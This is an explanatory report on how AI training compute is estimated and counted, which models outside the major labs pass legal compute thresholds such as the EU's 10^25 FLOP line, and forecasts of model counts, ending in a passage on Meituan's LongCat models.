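# Large AI training runs outside the well-known labs, and how well regulation covers them

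## Training compute, how it is estimated, and the rules that depend on it

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) running for weeks or months. Most writing about who does this concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but delivery firms, state-owned phone carriers, oil companies, trading firms and government-backed programmes also train large models or own the chips to do so. Some startups skip most of the training by building on a model that another developer has already trained. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was also little known until its R1 model made it famous in January 2025.

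Forecasters want a record of these runs because it helps them tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. *Please Report Your Compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives this as one reason for developers to publish their compute figures, though few do. Export policy officials want the record because knowing who trained which models on which chips is good evidence of whether US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China work.

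Regulators have the most direct stake in compute estimates, since several laws now impose duties based on how much computation went into a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking a figure that a developer has declared from the harder task of finding a run that nobody declared, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For undeclared runs, they suggest identity checks at cloud providers, a register of large chip clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and closer scrutiny of any model that performs suspiciously well for its stated compute. They doubt that these measures would be comprehensive without new laws or international agreements.

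### Counting operations

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A training run fits the parameters to data, from the first step to the finished model. During the run, the model predicts each next token in the training text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

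A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of them over the whole run. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same title as the Commission study, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The legal thresholds are hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times larger.

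Anyone who knows the size of the model and the length of its training text can estimate the total. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

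compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

If a developer trained a hypothetical model with 800 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 30 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute would be 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula counts only active parameters, which matters because many large models are now mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts are not used for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so they add nothing to the compute. Putting all 800 billion of the invented model's parameters into the formula would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is sixteen times too high. That error would move the model from just under the European Union's threshold for the riskiest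 models to above every threshold now in law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. This compute grows with the length of the passage, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

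### Counting chips

A developer may publish nothing about its model and still leave traces of its hardware. In that case the estimate runs through the machines:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the invented model's developer used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 66 days. The Commission's guidelines put the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. Chips never sustain their peak, because they wait for data from memory and for results from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak they achieve. At 40% utilisation, the training compute is 4,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (5.7 × 10^6 seconds), which again comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This method needs no correction for mixture-of-experts models, since an idle expert uses no computing time.

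The agreement is exact because the numbers were chosen to agree. In practice, utilisation is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, puts it at 30–50% for large distributed runs; Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. Using Epoch AI's range, an outsider who knew only the number of chips and days would estimate the invented run at between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold of 10^25.

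Compute estimates also depend on the number format used in training. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can throw the peak speed off by a factor of two. Epoch AI had to make such a guess in its worked example, OpenAI's ImageGPT from 2020, because OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s but no number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a major company in 2020 would probably have used it. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, it estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

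Earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues found that the two methods typically give estimates within a factor of two of each other, even with some guessing. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, to avoid guessing utilisation. But Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, partly because developers guard their architectures and datasets more closely than their chip counts. Investigators can rarely choose between the methods when the developer is obscure. They count operations if they find a technical paper that gives parameters and tokens, and use the hardware method if they find a procurement record that gives the number of chips. Where neither exists, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores.

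The reliability of a compute estimate depends on the information behind it. Epoch AI grades its estimates by 90% confidence interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Even a "confident" estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a range of 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. The Commission requires developers, who have the training logs, to estimate their own compute to within 30%. An outside estimate close to a legal threshold is seldom enough to settle whether the run crossed it, but it is a reason to ask the developer.

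Compute totals also depend on what is counted. For its higher threshold, the Commission counts pre-training (the long initial run on bulk data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of any private synthetic training data, including samples that the developer discarded. If the developer started from existing parameters, the compute behind those parameters counts as well. The Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and, in distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the compute that trained the "parent" model. This last exclusion favors small developers who learn from large models. Heim and Koessler wanted a simpler rule that counted only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. A public database and a legal notification can therefore give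 different figures for the same model, and both can be correct.

### From compute to money

The chip count and training time in the hardware formula can also be used to estimate rental cost. The invented run used 4,000 chips for 66 days, or about 6.3 million chip-hours. The same FLOP would cost $12.7 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, or $25 million at $4.

A dollar figure in a press report is a poor guide to compute unless the report also gives the date, the chip and the price. Rental prices change with supply and demand, and newer chips perform more operations per hour. Firms that own their hardware have different costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* describes a large gap between what technology companies pay internally for compute and what a customer would pay for the same amount. Google may spend less per hour on its own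 chips, but it first paid to develop several generations of them. A rental estimate also covers only the final training run, and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

Over the long run a dollar buys more FLOP each year, so the cost of reaching a legal threshold fixed in FLOP falls. On the same assumptions as before (H100 chips, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour), 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A university department could afford 10^23 FLOP. A 10^25 run is a serious but ordinary project for a large company in any industry, which largely explains why delivery firms and phone carriers appear in the record.

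### The legal triggers

The EU's AI Act uses two compute figures. The first helps identify general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently do a wide range of different tasks. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet the criterion are not general-purpose, and some that don't meet it are. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model can also meet the compute threshold when a larger one does not. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls short at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold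 at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. These rules have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

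American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

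South Korea also set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, took the figure from the ministry's notice of the draft decree, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the same figure for the decree now in effect. The guide also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. The law applies to foreign firms whose systems affect users in South Korea, but Cooley puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000.

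The oldest of these triggers was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The order required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the models' parameters, and share the results of safety tests.

| Rule | Compute trigger | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
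|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | In force since January 2026 |
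| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology; broad impact on fundamental rights | In effect since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
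| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Revoked January 2025 |

### Is compute a good trigger?

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a regulatory threshold. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily and can estimate before training starts, when a regulator still has time to act. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares academics and small firms. Finally, it correlates with capability, which regulators care about. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. The link between error and particular abilities is looser. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather abruptly at around 2 ×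 10^22 FLOP.

Defenders of compute thresholds propose them as a first filter: the threshold identifies models for scrutiny, and evaluations of what each model can do then determine which safeguards it needs. Much criticism of thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of risk, but their defenders do not claim that it measures risk. The filter can still fail if too many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

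The main objection to compute thresholds is that a growing number of capable models will fall below them as algorithms improve. Research that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites found that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that rate holds, there will be four doublings in three years, and a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start will take about 6 × 10^23 at the end. Developers who follow the frontier gain most, since they can adopt methods that others paid to discover.

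Compute spent after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can perform far better than its training compute would suggest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass and perhaps 10^24 if it can sample repeatedly. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute. The 2025 Commission study, which Heim co-wrote, concedes that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and lists this kind of reasoning among the causes.

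*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes replacing training compute as the measure with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and of the compute a model uses when it runs. This would probably follow capability more closely. But training compute was attractive because the developer can know it before release, and the new measure loses that advantage. How long a model reasons depends on whoever runs it, and anyone can run a downloadable model.

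Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, even though efficiency gains seem to call for lower thresholds. They argue that 10^25 now captures too many models for a regulator to examine properly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to single out the ten or twenty most advanced models in the world, and the main disagreement is over whether that is the right aim. A threshold that rises with the frontier will, by design, exempt a developer who reaches last year's frontier a year late. Catching a fixed level of capability would instead require lowering the threshold over time, which would cover more such developers every year. California's legislature chose to follow the frontier, but included in the statute a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and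 need further legislation.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed the EU to raise its 10^25 FLOP threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would pass the threshold within months.

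## Epoch AI's public count of large models and forecasts of its growth

Epoch AI keeps the fullest public list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its researchers identified 33 such models and thought another 22 probably fell below the threshold, but could not be sure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI trained 23 of the 33, and seven other developers trained the remaining ten.

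### How the search worked

The researchers first exhaustively reviewed the recent releases of seven companies they knew had enough chips for a run of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. They briefly checked other developers that already had a notable model in the database.

Epoch AI searched for lesser-known developers mainly by looking at their models' test results. It used scores on common benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, including MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It also used Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, which were the original GPT-4, Inflection-2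 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, Epoch AI searched two Chinese leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, where a model only had to beat models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

They then estimated each candidate's training compute, using either the number of parameters and training tokens or the number of chips and training time, where the developer had published enough. They did not count fine-tuned versions separately, so Llama 3.1 405B and its many variants add only one to the total.

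Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. All ten speculative entries are models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and eight of them have no compute figure. GPT-4.1, for instance, is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more chips by the time it released GPT-4.1. A well-known lab's model can be listed partly because the lab is known to have the chips. An equally good model from an obscure developer with an unknown number of chips would more likely be among the 22 doubtful cases, if the researchers noticed it at all.

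The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total is best read as a count for that time. In late November 2026 Epoch AI still gave totals of 33 and 22, although its whole database had grown to more than 3,700 models. At least one large model, xAI's Grok 4, is missing from the 33, even though Epoch AI elsewhere puts its training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

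When a developer has published too little about a language model for either of the usual methods, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers plot the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, where models do little better than guess, and near a perfect score. They then find the model's score on the curve and read off the corresponding compute. The final figure is the median of the estimates from the different benchmarks.

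Taking a median helps because a single benchmark can give a badly wrong compute estimate when scores are near the maximum. Suppose, hypothetically, that models score 50% on a benchmark at 10^24 FLOP and 88% at 10^25. On a standard sigmoid through those points, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to 26% more compute, but a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 2.4 times as much. A few lucky answers on a nearly solved benchmark could therefore double the estimate.

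Algorithmic progress is another source of error, since a curve fitted to old models would give figures that are too high for new ones. The researchers therefore fitted their curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models they estimated, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on compute used while answering. Leaving out reasoning models is a more serious limitation now, because most leading models reason before they answer.

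The researchers tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data, refitting the curves and comparing the estimates with the true figures. They removed some models one at a time and the Llama 3 family as a group.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
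| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Across all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, which scored unusually well for its compute. A high score from an efficient training method looks the same on the curve as a high score from a larger run. Estimates for an unfamiliar developer with its own techniques are likely to have this kind of error.

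Two of the seven estimates wrongly put models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3 70B both used less. If benchmark scores put another model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of 2.2 times in either direction would give a range from 5 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25, and a fivefold error would give 2.2 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^25. Scores alone can't show that such a model crossed the threshold. Allowing for a fivefold overestimate, the estimate would have to be at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP to show that the model had reached it.

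### The ten models from outside the five labs

| Developer | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure |
| Inflection | Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted upwards |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
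| Mistral | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and rental prices |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Earlier model, cluster details and benchmark scores |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |

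Six of these estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so correcting a modest overestimate would take any of those models off the list. The lowest estimate for a model from the five well-known labs is higher, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

One of the two entries for Inflection, an American chatbot startup, depends on a judgement call. Inflection reported the compute for Inflection-2, but for Inflection-2.5 it said only that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The researchers raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because they assumed that the newer model, which outperformed the older one, had used at least as much compute. For Mistral Large, from the French startup Mistral, they divided the known cost of training by the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. The estimate for GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese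 startup Zhipu (now Z.ai), is the highest of the ten, but it is based on benchmark scores. If it is too high by the average error, the model is still above the threshold, at 1.6 × 10^25, but if it is five times too high, the figure falls to 7.2 × 10^24.

Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance are giant technology companies, and Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu are AI startups. Only Aramco, an oil company, is from outside the technology industry. DeepSeek is well known but has no model among the 33.

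### The wider search above 10^23 FLOP

An earlier search used a much lower threshold and looked harder for unfamiliar names. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reported 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission now uses to help identify general-purpose models. Another 86 might have passed it, but their developers had published too little to tell. The three Epoch AI researchers checked every model with at least a billion parameters on Papers With Code, a website that paired research papers with their code, and every model of that size with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face. Searches of the academic literature found no large model that the other methods had missed.

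The searches in other languages were more productive. Rahman and colleagues chose fifteen languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Korean, and used the most popular search engines for each. They looked at the top 100 results for three to six AI keywords. On the Chinese search engine Baidu, they searched for translations of phrases such as "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" and found many models they had not known about. They then automated the process with a program that searched for AI news in five of the languages each month, covering all fifteen every three months. They aimed to find any model within three months of its release. By July 2026, Epoch AI ran an automated Google search every week, its staff added other models by hand, and it expected to record most major models within two weeks of release.

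Developers in the United States had trained 43 of the 81 models found in the 2024 search, those in China 19, those in Britain 6 and those in other single countries 10. The remaining three were multinational projects. Companies working alone had trained 71 of the models and government institutions two.

The range of countries has widened since. In August 2026, Our World in Data's chart *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), built on Epoch AI's data, covered 20 countries and territories with at least one model above 10^23 FLOP, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Bulgaria and Ukraine. The chart assigns models to the countries where their authors' institutions are located, so one model can count for several countries. The largest runs are far more concentrated. The commentator Poleg, also using Epoch AI's data, found that the United States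 and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute of frontier models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's set of notable models, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The five well-known labs produced about half of them. A model can qualify as notable for its citations, number of users, historical importance, a record score or a development cost above $1 million, so the count includes small models too.

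Chinese developers may be underrepresented in all these figures. Epoch AI has made a particular effort to find Chinese models but says its coverage of them may still be worse, though it thinks few are missing near the frontier. In data from January 2025, it found that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 elsewhere. If Epoch AI had missed some recent large Chinese runs, the real difference in growth rates would be smaller.

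### What the count misses

The database can include only models that have become public. Rahman and colleagues did not know how many large models developers had kept secret, and did not try to work out which organisations could have trained them. Even the well-known labs could have many secret models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, and that a lab with one million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI has released far fewer models than that capacity would allow, though it also needs the chips for its users and its experiments.

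Commercial products are hard to classify even when they are public. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT used a model from OpenAI or one of Salesforce's own. Cybersecurity firms such as Darktrace rarely publish technical details of their products. A company that trains a model for internal use has even less reason to publish anything, and no reason to submit the model to a leaderboard. Datasets of chip clusters can at least show which companies have enough computing capacity for a large training run.

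Image and video generators lack shared benchmarks, so Epoch AI's researchers compared the quality of each model's output with that of a model whose compute they knew. For video, they used Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. They put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above the threshold because users preferred their output and both companies had plenty of chips. Two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, also performed well, but the researchers thought their developers had probably used less than 10^25 FLOP and placed both models among the 22 doubtful cases. They found no image generator above the threshold, and no publicly disclosed model for audio, biology or games above it either.

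Coverage is much thinner at lower levels of compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them qualified as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. At 10^25 FLOP, the definition of notable should exclude almost no models, since a run of that size qualifies on cost alone. Such a model can still be left out if its developer discloses nothing.

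### Two forecasts of the number of models

Two teams used the set of notable models to forecast how many models would pass each threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts with the world's total supply of AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes.

The forecast of model counts combines two growth rates. Training compute in the database grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a more detailed projection of chip production and use gave 3.4 times a year for all AI workloads. The forecast gives the second figure three times as much weight, which produces a median of about 4.1 times a year. It then assumes that 40% of all AI compute will go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

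Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models using a pattern in the data, in which models ten times larger together get roughly ten times as much of the total. In 2023 the largest model, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of 1.35 × 10^26 for all the models in the database. About 90% of the total went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, and about 9% to models in the next band down. For future years they assumed the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the total, which limits the number of developers who could train a model of that size to between twenty and two. They then drew models at random from each size band until the band's compute was used up, and ran this simulation 1,000 times.

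Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run from the money spent on its chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then worked down to smaller models using the number of notable models each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of models across sizes. The median scenario extends past trends, with the largest run's compute growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after developers complete the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030.

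The table gives cumulative totals. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
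| Above 10^26, Epoch AI | about 10 | about 30 (10–80) | about 80 | not given |

Epoch AI expected 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 in its median scenario, 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The two forecasts broadly agree for 2026, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from the same database and share its gaps.

Kumar and Manning found that their 90% intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, which they called considerable evidence for their forecast. The evidence is weaker than that because they set the model's inputs using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested. Epoch AI ran a harder test by withholding later data from a simplified version of its method, which extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware. Across four high thresholds,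 this version missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five when given data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when given data up to 2019.

Neither forecast gives the number of models that the EU will have to supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act does not cover models offered only outside the EU, such as in China, and may not cover some image and video generators. However, companies that modify an existing model may acquire their own duties, and the forecasts leave out modified models.

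### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run, as an alternative to a fixed one. For example, every three months a regulator would look up the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute.

The number of new models covered each year would then stay roughly constant. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. If the threshold were about a third of the largest run, the median would be 6 to 8 a year, and at about a thirtieth it would be 20 to 24. A regulator with a fixed staff might well prefer a steady number to a total that keeps growing.

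The drawback is that one company's run can move the threshold for everybody. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest figure on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, so a one-tenth rule would have started at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised the starting point to 4.6 × 10^25. All ten models from outside the five well-known labs fall between these two thresholds, so a developer who repeated any of those runs today would be exempt. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest run to tell whether the rules applied to them, and many labs no longer publish it.

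### The forecasts against the evidence from 2026

The 2025 forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP looks about right. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's counts of 24 models at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, and the list reached 33 around the middle of the year. At that pace it would have reached a little over 40 by the end of the year, close to the median forecast of 45. Some of the increase may come from older models that Epoch AI found late.

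Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models by the end of 2026. Epoch AI has not updated its total of 33, so the gap reflects the state of the list more than the accuracy of the forecast. Other evidence from 2026 is relevant to the growth rates behind both forecasts, starting with the size of the largest run. Growth of 4.6 times a year from Grok-3 would have taken the largest run past 10^27 FLOP within about six months. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

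Part of the explanation is that developers ran short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in all. He expected no new run of that size before 2027. Additional training for reasoning gave similar gains at a fraction of the cost.

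Secrecy may be the other part of the explanation. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest models. A larger run could have taken place without outsiders being able to estimate its compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but their interval included zero.

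The supply of chips has grown roughly as expected. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The more cautious of Kumar and Manning's two sources had assumed that the total stock of chips would grow 2.25 times a year and that AI developers would use a growing share of it. If compute keeps growing at this rate while the largest runs don't get larger, there will be enough for many more runs at 10^25 FLOP, and the number of models above the European threshold could rise quickly.

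Far fewer models are publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its probable range starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Kumar and Manning forecast 3 to 11 such models for the end of 2025 and 12 to 38 for the end of 2026. On the mid-2025 list, the largest model from a developer outside the five well-known labs was Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at a little over a third of the American threshold.

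## Meituan's LongCat-2.0: a delivery company at the European threshold

In June 2026, the Beijing food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which anyone can download. It came out about a year after the newest models on Epoch AI's list. The usual formula gives a training compute of 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, less than one per cent above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

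### Why a delivery company trains models

Meituan set up its LongCat team in 2023, according to *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Meituan has used its earlier models in assistants in its app that recommend restaurants and hotels, order food and book rooms. Alibaba is pushing the same kind of service. Chinese consumers are spending cautiously and Meituan's margins have shrunk, so it may also want income beyond delivery. Meituan designed LongCat-2.0 mainly for programming and has not disclosed what the model will do in the app.

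Other consumer internet companies train large models too. ByteDance has a model on Epoch AI's list, and Alibaba develops the Qwen models. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) write in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that companies outside AI, such as Meituan, build good language models from scratch more often in China than elsewhere. They also argue that large platform companies can afford bigger research bets than startups.

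Meituan is easier to track than a company that keeps its models private, because it has released the parameters of its main models and described how it trained them.

### From LongCat-Flash to LongCat-2.0

Meituan released its first LongCat model in September 2025. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters that saves compute in an unusual way. In each layer, a router picks 12 of 768 experts for each token, but 256 of the 768 do no computation and return their input unchanged. The router can send easy tokens to more of these idle experts and hard tokens to fewer, so the number of active parameters varies from 18.6 to 31.3 billion and averages about 27 billion.

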